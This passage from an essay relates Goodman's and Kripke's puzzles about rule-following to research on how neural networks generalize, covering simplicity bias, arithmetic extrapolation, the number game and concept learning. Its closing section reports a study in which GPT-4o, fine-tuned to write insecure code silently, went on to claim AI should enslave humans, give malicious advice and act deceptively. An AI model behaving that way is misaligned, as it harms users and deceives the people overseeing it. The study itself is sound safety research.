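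A preference for short rules could still be the reason people say 125. But because of Goodman's problem, we can't predict anything from that preference until we know which language the learner uses to measure a rule's length.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave a psychological answer in the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969). He held that people are born with a sense of similarity on which green things seem alike and grue things don't. He suggested that natural selection had favoured it, because animals whose sense of similarity leads them to bad predictions tend to die young. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), based his answer on the world rather than on psychology. He argued that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really resemble one another, and that a natural property is a better candidate for what a person means.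 On this view, we mean adding when we say "plus" because adding is more natural than "quadding".

Quine's answer is more useful than Lewis's for predicting what a learner will do. Even if Lewis is right about what people mean, a network could still learn quus unless something in its design or training also favours natural properties. Networks didn't evolve, so Quine's answer doesn't guarantee that they generalize as people do either, but it suggests looking for a built-in tendency that makes some functions easier to learn than others.

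### What a network computes before training

An experimenter can look for such a tendency in a network directly by setting the weights at random and seeing which functions result. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a small network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 units, and one output. Each input and the output could be 0 or 1. The inputs can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a function gives 0 or 1 for each combination. There are therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can represent nearly all of them.

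To measure a function's complexity, they listed its 128 outputs in binary order of the inputs, from 0000000 to 1111111. The function that copies the last digit of the input becomes 010101 and so on, while most functions produce strings that look random. They then estimated each string's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new patterns found when reading along the string. The order matters, since a strange enough one would make the copying function look random too. Goodman's problem therefore remains, although nobody chose binary order to suit the network.

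They drew random weights up to ten billion times. If the design favoured no function over any other, even that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. A curve fitted to the frequencies implies that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by a factor of about 10³⁹. All the frequent functions were simple, in line with a bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity:

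P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. Other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

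Training normally starts from random weights. If simple functions take up far more of the possible weight settings than complex ones, training is more likely to end at a simple function. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training is about equally likely to end at any of the settings that fit the examples. Mingard and colleagues cite later comparisons on several datasets that found this roughly true, but they acknowledge that the training method may add other biases.

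The bound implies that any strong bias will favour simple functions, but it doesn't explain why networks have a bias at all. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bias exists in the simplest network, a perceptron with no threshold, which outputs 1 if its weighted inputs add up to more than zero. The paper shows that with n inputs and random weights, the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

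The case of two inputs shows why. Suppose the first weight is larger in size, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. If both are positive, the network outputs 1 for 01, 10 and 11. If only the first is positive, it outputs 1 for 10 and 11. If only the second is positive, it outputs 1 just for 01, and if both are negative, it never outputs 1. These four cases are equally likely, and they give three, two, one and no 1s. With more inputs, each combination of signs still gives a different number of 1s, so each number is equally likely. But only one function never outputs 1, whereas a great many output 1 for about half the input combinations, and these share the same probability among them. The function that never outputs 1 is therefore far more likely than a typical one of the others. Adding layers with the usual ReLU operation, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative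 ones into zero, makes lopsided functions even more likely.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that every simple function is likely. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a function with five inputs whose outputs are the string 1001 repeated eight times. This function outputs 1 whenever the last two inputs match and ignores the other three. A person can state it in a few words, but it never turned up in 100 million random draws.

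### Weakening the bias

Networks favour simple functions and also do well on new inputs, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. To test this, Mingard and colleagues replaced ReLU with an S-shaped operation called tanh. In tanh networks, a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the simplicity bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64.

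About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with all 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the new cases right. When the function to learn was fairly simple, networks whose starting weights had a spread of 1 did much better, and the function they settled on most often was typically even simpler than the intended one. Networks with a spread of 8 tended to settle on functions more complex than the intended one and made many more mistakes. When the function to learn was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

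Yet even with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This preference was too weak for good generalization because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker than that, the complex functions together become much more likely than the simple ones, so a learner can generalize badly even though each complex function remains very unlikely.

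The bias disappears completely only in the limit, as the number of layers and the spread of the weights both go to infinity. In that limit, even two inputs that differ in a single digit produce unrelated signals by the last layer, and the network's answer to each input is like a separate coin toss. Such a network could fit any number of examples without learning anything about the next case, so it would be no more likely to write 1002 after 1000 than to write 1004. Engineers don't normally use settings near this limit, but the result shows that a sensible continuation depends on the network's design, since every network was given the same examples.

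### Which rules do people find easy?

Psychologists were measuring how hard people find different rules long before anyone took random samples of networks. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published experiments with eight objects that differ in three ways, such as black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. People had to learn which four objects belonged in one group and which four in the other. If we ignore which feature plays which part, there are only six types of grouping.

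Type I depends on a single feature, such as black against white. Type II depends on two features, and one group might contain the black squares and the white triangles. Types III, IV and V mostly follow a single feature but have exceptions. In type VI, changing any one feature moves an object to the other group, so people more or less have to memorize all eight objects. People learned type I fastest, then type II, then types III to V at about the same speed, and type VI last.

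Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, explained this order by description length. He counted how many times the shortest logical formula for a group mentions a feature. "Black" has one mention, "black and square, or white and triangular" has four, and the shortest formula for type VI has ten. He tested people on a much larger range of groupings and found that difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the length of the formula. Essentially the same measure tracked how often random weights produced a function in the networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues.

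But networks and people don't agree completely. The function that never turned up in 100 million draws is a type II grouping with some irrelevant features added, and type II is the second easiest for people to learn. Part of the reason may be that people can state the type II rule simply in their own language. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that people learn type II faster than type IV only under certain conditions, that the order can reverse, and that putting the rule into words seems to help.

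### The same lesson for 207 people and 207 networks

Random weights and learning times are rather different kinds of evidence. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, made a closer comparison by giving people and networks the same examples in the same order. They had 207 people sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern, which made eight kinds. The correct sorting followed Shepard's type V, in which a single feature, such as the wings, gives the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for two exceptions.

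Each person saw 240 bugs in five blocks of 48, with feedback after every answer, and then took a test without feedback. For 63 people, a quarter of the bugs in every block were exceptions. For 72 people, the exceptions rose from none in the first block to half in the last, and for the remaining 72 they fell from half to none. All three groups saw each bug equally often.

Each of the 207 networks had 32 hidden units and learned from the exact sequence of bugs that one of the people had seen. The researchers started the networks with very small weights and added noise to their hidden units to imitate the noise in human decisions.

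The researchers identified which strategy best fitted each learner's answers in each block: following the rule alone, following the rule and its exceptions, using some other single feature, always giving the same answer, or guessing. When exceptions were mixed in evenly throughout, 48 per cent of people were following the rule alone by the third block, and 25 per cent had also learned the exceptions. In the first block people got 44 per cent of the exceptions right, fewer than they would have by guessing, because they were already applying the rule to them. All 63 networks in this condition also fell below chance on the exceptions at some point in the first half of training.

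People's reaction times are consistent with this. Early on, they answered as quickly for exceptions as for other bugs, as if they had noticed nothing unusual. From the third block on, they took roughly 8 to 11 per cent longer for the exceptions.

In the final test the shares were as follows.

| Exceptions during training | People, rule alone | Networks, rule alone | People, rule and exceptions | Networks, rule and exceptions |
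|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 22% | 19% | 65% | 51% |
| Constant | 30% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Decreasing | 57% | 58% | 19% | 29% |

The order of the examples clearly changed what both people and networks learned, and in the same direction. The remaining learners guessed, always gave the same answer or used the wrong feature, and here people and networks matched less well. These learners made up 12.5 per cent of people but 29 per cent of networks when exceptions increased, and about 24 per cent of people but 12.5 per cent of networks when exceptions decreased.

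To measure how closely the networks resembled people overall, Rubruck and colleagues compared the share of people using each strategy with the share of networks using it, for every block and the test, and averaged the absolute differences. The average distance was 0.091 when they compared each group of people with the networks that had seen the same sequences. When they shuffled the networks among the three groups 5,000 times, the distance averaged 0.120 and was never as low as 0.091.

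The match is better than chance, but the baseline for chance was networks that had learned the same task from a different order of examples, not networks that answered at random. Those networks were already fairly close to people, and using the right order reduced the distance by about a quarter. The comparison is also between groups, which can contain the same proportion of rule-followers even if a network and the person whose bugs it saw ended up with different strategies.

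The researchers also chose the networks' settings to make them behave like people. They tried a range of learning rates and noise levels and kept the combination that came closest to average human accuracy in every condition, block and type of bug. They also chose the rate of random lapses, 30 per cent, to fit the human data. They didn't fit the strategy shares themselves, but a learner's accuracy on the two types of bug largely determines its strategy, so it is not very surprising that the two sets of learning curves look alike.

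Some of the results don't depend on this choice of settings. Training with increasing exceptions helped the networks learn the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings the researchers tried. They also kept the same settings for a second experiment with 1,027 new people, adjusting only the lapse rates. Before the main task, half the learners practised on different bugs with a one-feature rule, and the others with a rule that combined two features.

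After practice with one feature, 42 per cent of people learned the rule and exceptions by the last block when exceptions were evenly mixed, and 79 per cent did when exceptions increased gradually. After practice with two features, 51 and 73 per cent did. So people who had first learned a one-feature rule benefited more from the gradual introduction of exceptions, and the networks showed the same pattern. A short earlier lesson can evidently strengthen people's simplicity bias.

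The researchers could see why this happened in the networks. A network that starts from small weights first learns whatever accounts for most of the answers, here the wings. Its signals for features that don't seem to matter become very weak, and training then hardly changes the weights that would strengthen them. Gradually adding exceptions makes those features matter again. The reaction times suggest that something similar happens in people, but nobody measured it in their brains.

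With more exceptions, people did better on the ordinary bugs too, but the networks did slightly worse. This drop disappeared when the researchers added a final block with the usual mixture, so it happened because the networks had recently seen so many exceptions.

### When the simplest rule is not the intended one

A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is simple for the learner. Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that a network may rely entirely on the simplest feature that works, even if a more complex one predicts the answers just as well. Many networks trained to sort photographs used texture as a shortcut of this kind. According to Chang, Wang and Sun's *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Shah and colleagues concluded that too strong a bias toward simplicity leads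 to mistakes on data unlike the training data and makes networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same type of test. Each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph from CIFAR-10, and either one was enough to determine the label. A standard network learned to use only the digit. When the researchers made the digit uninformative, the network did no better than guessing, at 10 per cent, although every training picture had included an informative photograph.

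More data can change which feature a network relies on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to send the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes:

total cost = L(rule) + N × (average cost of correcting each label)

Suppose that a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and 0.6 bits per label to correct, while a rule based on shape takes 2,050 bits and only 0.1 bits per label. With 1,000 examples, colour costs 650 bits and shape 2,150. With 10,000 examples, colour costs 6,050 and shape 3,050. The two are equal at 4,000 examples, and beyond that the more complex rule is cheaper overall. (Some researchers offer a similar explanation for why fine-tuning on narrow examples can teach a broad lesson.)

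The experiments tested this with coloured handwritten digits. The intended task was to say whether a digit was low or high. Colour was an easy clue to learn but an unreliable one. A faint watermark at the edge of the image was very reliable, but using it meant memorizing many patterns. In one set-up, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, they relied on shape at first and on the watermark once they had enough examples to learn the patterns. The training-set sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes, though the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

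So with enough examples, a network may switch from the intended rule to a more complex one that predicts the training labels better. To prevent this, the additional examples have to include some where the watermark predicts the wrong label.

Marty and colleagues also deal unusually directly with the choice of language. They estimate L, the length of a rule, from how many mistakes a network makes before it has learned the rule, so a simple rule is by definition one that this kind of network learns quickly. They acknowledge that the length depends on the learner. The high correlation is less surprising as a result, because they used networks to measure the lengths and then predicted how other networks would behave. But their method avoids assuming that rules that are short for people are also short for networks. One could estimate L for people in the same way, by counting how many examples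 they need, and then check whether the two rankings agree.

Engineers can also change which rules are simple for a network. Teney and colleagues did so by replacing ReLU with operations adjusted to suit each task. This barely improved how well networks sorted ordinary pictures, and when they started from ReLU, they ended up with something very close to a smooth version of ReLU already in common use. They think this is because researchers developed modern networks largely by trial and error on pictures. On 16 sets of tabular data, such as records of electricity prices, the new operations helped networks catch up with decision trees, an older method that divides the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. In tables, a small change in a number can often change the answer abruptly. For example, the number for the day of the week may differ by only 1 between Friday and Saturday but still make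 a large difference to the answer.

In larger models, too, the best strength of the simplicity bias depends on the task. Chang and colleagues varied it in versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. Models with a stronger bias tended to do better on pictures from unfamiliar sources but also to be easier to fool with deliberate changes to the pictures.

Teney and colleagues found the clearest mismatch with people in arithmetic. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 27, which takes a single line to state. Networks with ReLU often memorize the examples in such tasks long before they do well on new ones, and some never do. A network with a wave-shaped operation instead learned this rule about ten times as fast. Across 22 similar tasks, networks with ReLU averaged 20 per cent accuracy, while networks with one new operation adjusted to all the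 tasks together averaged 62 per cent. Remainders repeat as the numbers grow, just as a wave does, so a network built from waves can express the rule more simply than one built from ReLUs.

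## Do networks continue numbers, sums and rules as people do?

Ordinary addition offers the closest real test of quus, because an experimenter can choose every sum a network learns from. Kripke's imaginary person had never added a number as large as 57. An experimenter can easily put a network in the same position by training it only on numbers up to 999 and then testing it on larger ones.

### A network that learned a kind of quus

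Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers. The network then got nearly every new three-digit sum right and every longer sum wrong. For 1,349 + 2,705 it gave 1,054, which is the sum of 349 and 705. The researchers compared its answers with a simple formula for all pairs of numbers up to 9,999, and the two always agreed:

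f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

Here a mod 1000 is the remainder after dividing a by 1000. The function gives the correct sum when both numbers are below 1000 and a wrong one for every other pair. A second network, which had learned multiplication, likewise answered 3,128 × 4,256 with the product of 128 and 256.

So a learner has done something like what Kripke's sceptic imagined, though its behaviour looks less odd once we know what input it received. Each number was padded with zeros to five digits, so 349 appeared as 00349. The first two digits were zero in every training example, so a network that ignored them had the same training loss as one that used them.

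*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains why training didn't correct this. A transformer takes in all the characters of a sum at once, so it needs a marker for each one's position. In the usual "absolute" scheme, every position has its own marker, so what the network learns about adding hundreds doesn't carry over to thousands. The training answers don't help either, because two three-digit numbers always add up to less than 2,000, so the thousands digit is always 0 or 1.

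They also trained networks to add four-digit numbers and give only the remainder after dividing the sum by 100 or by 101. The network that divided by 100 was right for every length they tried, up to nine digits. The one that divided by 101 was never right for five-digit numbers and right about 1 per cent of the time for longer ones.

We should expect this if both networks use only the last four digits. The earlier digits never affect the last two digits of a sum, which are its remainder when divided by 100. But 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so each ten thousand the network leaves out puts its answer off by one. Both networks went on in the same deviant way, but the one trained on remainders for 100 would have passed any test of the intended rule.

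Networks can also fail on sums no larger than the ones they were trained on. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained a network on one-digit and three-digit sums, and it couldn't add two-digit numbers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small network on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. The network got 92 per cent right. When the same sums had one more zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, a change a person would hardly notice, it got 0.08 per cent right.

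Shintani then trained networks on both layouts, which partly fixed that problem but exposed another. The networks treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign of a carry, because it had always been 0 or 1 in the training sums. After further training examples aimed at one fault after another, a slightly larger network reached 82 per cent accuracy on the hardest three-digit sums.

### Building the missing bias in

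Transformers can add numbers of any length. *ALTA* (2024) showed this by translating an addition program directly into a transformer's weights, without training. The resulting model got every tested sum right, with numbers of up to 50 digits. The early failures therefore happened because training produced weights that didn't add correctly, although the design allowed weights that did.

Changing the position marks made networks much better at adding numbers longer than those they were trained on. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), networks with absolute marks learned to add numbers of up to five digits, but got at most 3.1 per cent of sums right with six digits and none with more. Networks whose marks showed only the distance between two characters got 21.3 per cent right with 20 digits. In 2024 McLeish and colleagues marked each digit by its place within its own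 number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their network added 100-digit numbers with about 99 per cent accuracy. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024) reported no errors on numbers of up to 1,000 digits, using a training method designed for this task.

In each case, someone who already knew that every column works the same way built that knowledge into the network or its training. The networks didn't learn it from the examples alone, and even with help the outcome could depend on luck. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) repeated the same kind of training ten times on sums of up to 40 digits. All the runs ended with almost no loss, but they differed greatly in how well they added longer numbers. Children who have passed the same arithmetic test don't usually differ this much when the numbers get longer.

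Barman and colleagues found the same sudden drop in language models already trained on large amounts of text. They trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on sums of up to 20 digits. With ordinary marks, it got no sums right beyond 20 digits. With marks like those of McLeish and colleagues, it got 73 per cent right with one or two extra digits and 34 per cent with three or four.

In another test, larger models were given a prompt that explained the rule, which was to add the last digits and the carry, write down the result, and repeat with the remaining digits. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but only 39 of 100 with 35 digits. Even at five digits, it wrote out the steps correctly for just 24 of the 90 sums it got right. Wittgenstein's pupil could understand an instruction in an odd way, but this model may have understood the rule correctly and been unable to keep applying it, or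 may have ignored it and found the sums another way.

### Quus or a slip?

Large models' mistakes in addition look different from those of the small networks. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 a hundred sums of each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs. That version made mistakes only when it didn't use a program or when it miscopied the program's result.

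Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9 per cent of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a misalignment, it shifts one number sideways, so that its answer to 555555 + 123456 begins like the answer to 5555550 + 123456.

The carry errors behave like slips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of getting through n of them is

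P(no carry error) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 close carries. If p, the chance of an error at each one, is 1 per cent, the model would get all of them right 86 per cent of the time. Bie and colleagues found that this formula described several models quite well. No model switched to another rule at a particular number.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces such slips to the order in which models write. Models write the leftmost digit first, before working out the columns to the right, and look only one column ahead. In 348 + 256, the tens add up to 9, so they carry into the hundreds only if the units carry too. Looking one column ahead therefore isn't enough to tell whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. A person adding on paper avoids this problem by starting at the right, but still sometimes forgets a carry.

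The misalignments are less like human mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places. It apparently reads digits in groups of three, as GPT-5 does, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. A careless pupil may write a number one column too far to the left, but has no reason to be more accurate with 60-digit numbers than with 59-digit ones.

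Bie and colleagues didn't test people, and few people could add two 50-digit numbers without writing anything down. A fair comparison would let people use paper and let models use a calculator or write out their steps, and the gap would be much smaller. Length matters for some models even on short sums. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found accuracy between 97.7 and 99.6 per cent with two-digit numbers and lower accuracy with four and six digits.

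### Which numbers go with 16?

Sums have a correct answer that people can check. Psychologists use the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, to compare learners when the examples leave the answer open. The player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and says which other numbers from 1 to 100 probably fit it too. Given 16 alone, a player might accept 17 because it is close, 20 because it is even, or 32 because it is a power of two. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people choose powers of two.

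Tenenbaum's model treats this as a calculation with probabilities. It considers many concepts h, including rules like "even numbers" and intervals like "20 to 30", and works out how probable each one is given the examples X:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, meaning how plausible the concept was before any examples. If the examples are a random draw from the concept, then for n examples that all belong to h,

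P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

This favours small concepts, and more strongly with each example. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the single example 16 favours powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. The four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. But the same four examples also favour "powers of two except 32" over all six powers by about 2 to 1, because it has only five members. Only the prior keeps the model from choosing that quus-like concept. To decide whether a new number belongs, the model averages over all the concepts, weighting each by its probability.

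Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave this game to OpenAI's o1-mini, asking it about every number from 1 to 100 for each of 255 sets of examples. They averaged its answers over ten runs and compared them with existing human answers. Given one number, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a rule with it, such as other multiples of 5. The model mostly accepted only the number it was given. With two examples it began to generalize, and with three it found rules much as people did.

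To see where the difference came from, Bazigaran and Sohn fitted several versions of the Bayesian model to both. The figures below are distances between a version's answers and a learner's, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, equal weight on rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting weight on rules | 0.30 | 0.49 |
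| Ignores the size of concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior and uses the concept that best fits the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The best-fitting weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so intervals played no role in the fit for o1-mini. This small difference hardly explains the reluctance to generalize from one number. The last row explains it better. A learner who has seen only 15 and ignores the prior will choose the concept that contains only 15, because no other concept makes that example as probable.

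Three other models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, generalized less and showed less orderly patterns. All four models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for later ones. The human answers are averages over at least nine people. Some of their gradual decline around an example could come from different people using different cutoffs, which ten runs of one model would not reproduce.

Some networks compare numbers less accurately when the numbers are close. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model picked the larger of two three-digit numerals correctly 97 per cent of the time when one was half the other, but only 68 per cent of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People also find digits harder to compare when they are close in value.

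### Learning what "wudsy" means

The number game has no feedback. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared people and language models on a longer task with corrections. The human data came from an experiment by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, who showed people groups of one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size. People guessed which objects were "wudsy" and then saw the right answers. Of the 112 rules for what counted as "wudsy", 34 combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", and the others depended on the rest of the group, as in "the only blue object".

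Loo and colleagues described the objects to the models in words. Over the last quarter of the lesson, people averaged 83.5 per cent correct, and Gemma-7B, a fairly small model from Google, averaged 84.0 per cent. GPT-4 did better than people on the first type of rule (98.7 per cent against 93.2) but worse on the second (73.7 against 79.2).

Similar scores could still come from different mistakes, so the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers to one list of objects for each rule and tested it on another list. For every object, they compared the share of people who called it wudsy with the probability Gemma gave to that answer. Gemma accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than the best available Bayesian model, which had logical concepts built in. Gemma also often made mistakes at the same points in a lesson as people did. When the researchers fine-tuned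 it on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate (92.7 per cent) but accounted for only 57.6 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

To check whether the model had just memorized how people respond to each rule, Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning. The model predicted people's answers on those about as well as on the rules it had seen. But many of the 20 shared parts with those rules, such as "circle" and "blue" in a different combination. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea none of the 112 rules had used. The model also never learned "same colour as another object", which people picked up by the end of the lesson.

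When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, the statements agreed with its own choices about 96 per cent of the time. For the simpler rules, 44 per cent of its final statements were equivalent to the correct rule, though they were often long-winded. For example, it gave "circle or blue" as "blue or (yellow or green circle)". None of its final statements were correct for rules that depended on the rest of the group. For "same colour as another object", it listed particular sizes, shapes and colours that fitted only 39 per cent of the objects it had seen. It seems to have described the examples one after another instead of finding what they had in common. People may do this too, but when Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants for the rule, the descriptions were too vague to compare.

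### New combinations of familiar words

Someone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" will understand "jump twice". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that neural networks trained on many such commands almost always failed to make this kind of inference. Critics had argued since the 1980s that networks lacked compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating the previous circle three times. People studied a few examples and then had to carry out new instructions. They gave the intended answer about 81 per cent of the time, and many of their mistakes followed simple habits, such as turning each word into one circle.

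The network compared with people was an ordinary transformer, but it was trained in an unusual way, called metalearning, or learning to learn. Its training examples came from a long series of small languages in which words kept changing meaning, so it could succeed only by working out each language from the examples. After this training, it gave the intended answer about 82 per cent of the time and made mistakes like those people make. Some of those mistakes had been deliberately included in the training examples, so the similarity in errors is partly imitation.

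*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work in which researchers used metalearning to produce networks that form categories from simpler parts or use a new word after a few examples. Ordinary language models also became good at combining ideas they are unlikely to have encountered together, even without metalearning. They can still make mistakes after small changes in spelling or tone that wouldn't bother a person.

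### What a network gets from human text

Griffiths and colleagues go further and argue that training on a lot of text can change a network's inductive biases. Suppose a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to suggest another. It might say "3,4 -> 5", treating the characters as numbers in order, or "3,4 -> 3", which reuses more of the original characters. The first answer comes naturally to people who have spent years counting. If they are right, a network trained on human text can also favor the first answer, even if an untrained network of the same design would not.

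Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) suggest in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that learning to predict text is a kind of metalearning. This makes sense, because predicting the next word often requires picking up a pattern from earlier in the passage. A network that has practised this on billions of passages may be quick to pick up a new pattern in a prompt. Some human biases, such as the shape bias, are partly learned as well.

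The argument explains why Gemma could do so well on wudsy objects without built-in logic. But the study didn't include a version of Gemma without its earlier training, so we can't tell how much that training contributed. Earlier training on text also wasn't enough for another language model, Lucie-7B, to add longer numbers the way it added shorter ones. After Barman and colleagues trained it on sums, it was 98.6 per cent accurate up to 30 digits but 2.3 per cent accurate with three or four more.

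Large models also learn from far more language than people do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person experiences 10 to 100 million words, while large models learn from trillions. Models trained on only as many words as a person experiences are much less impressive. Models may need more text because they start with weaker biases than people have, or different ones, even if they end up with similar biases.

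Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, take a middle position in a dispute with linguists and psychologists about whether language models can teach us anything about human language. They hold that models share some but not all of people's inductive biases, and that these biases act more as preferences than as strict limits on what a model can learn. For example, models find English easier to learn than altered versions with rules that no known language has, but they can still learn some of those versions. In one experiment, people also learned an "impossible" form of Italian about as well as the real one.

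One of their examples works much like plus and quus. "The girl can sing" becomes the question "Can the girl sing?" A learner who has seen only short sentences like this might conclude that the first helping verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's helping verb does. The two rules give different results for "The girl who is reading can sing". The first gives "Is the girl who reading can sing?", a mistake that English speakers rarely make, and the second gives "Can the girl who is reading sing?" Earlier networks tended to learn the first rule. In later work cited by Futrell and Mahowald, networks trained on the same examples with a more realistic objective learned the second.

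### Matching answers without matching what produces them

A network may give the same answers as people because it weighs the examples as they do, or because it has learned from so many human answers that it can reproduce them without weighing the examples that way. The two explanations are hard to distinguish on familiar questions, but on new ones a network that relies on reproducing human answers has none to copy, so its answers may differ from people's.

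Philip Resnik, a critic to whom Futrell and Mahowald reply, compares this to sharks and dolphins. Both find prey, but sharks can sense its electric field and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a dolphin scientist would still learn a lot from a shark. That seems right, but someone using only knowledge of dolphins to predict where a shark would hunt would also need to know when the two senses give different results.

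Russin and colleagues describe a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in the 1980s for a similar case. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker knows what each name and predicate means, and another has memorized the hundred sentences as wholes. They agree on all of them. Then both learn one new sentence, which contains a new name. Only the first speaker can understand that name with the other nine predicates.

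The same method would work on wudsy objects. GPT-4 restated the rule "not circle" as "triangle or rectangle", which is equivalent as long as there are only three shapes. A learner who meant "not circle" would call a hexagon wudsy, but one who meant "triangle or rectangle" wouldn't. Loo and colleagues' majority and minority rules came close to this sort of test because they needed an idea missing from the fine-tuning, and the close match with people disappeared on those rules.

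Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing networks' and people's mistakes, hesitation and stated reasons as well as their scores, on tasks unlike anything in the training text. The comparison is most informative when nobody has trained the network to match the human results. Researchers can also examine how a network produces its answers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four language models that got at least 98.5 per cent of simple sums right and found separate internal pathways for the different digits, even in models that process several digits as one unit. Researchers can find out what a network relies on by changing the activity in one pathway and seeing which part of the answer changes. They can then choose new sums for which the network's method and the one people learn at school should give different answers.

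## Does a narrow lesson spread where people would expect?

Examples of conduct leave more doubt than sums do about what lesson a learner will draw. Suppose an apprentice electrician learns from his employer to skimp on hidden wiring. He might go on to skimp only on wiring, or he might also overcharge customers and lie to them. Either would be consistent with his training. Companies face the same uncertainty when they fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

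### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. They called this emergent misalignment, where a "misaligned" system is one that doesn't behave as people intend.

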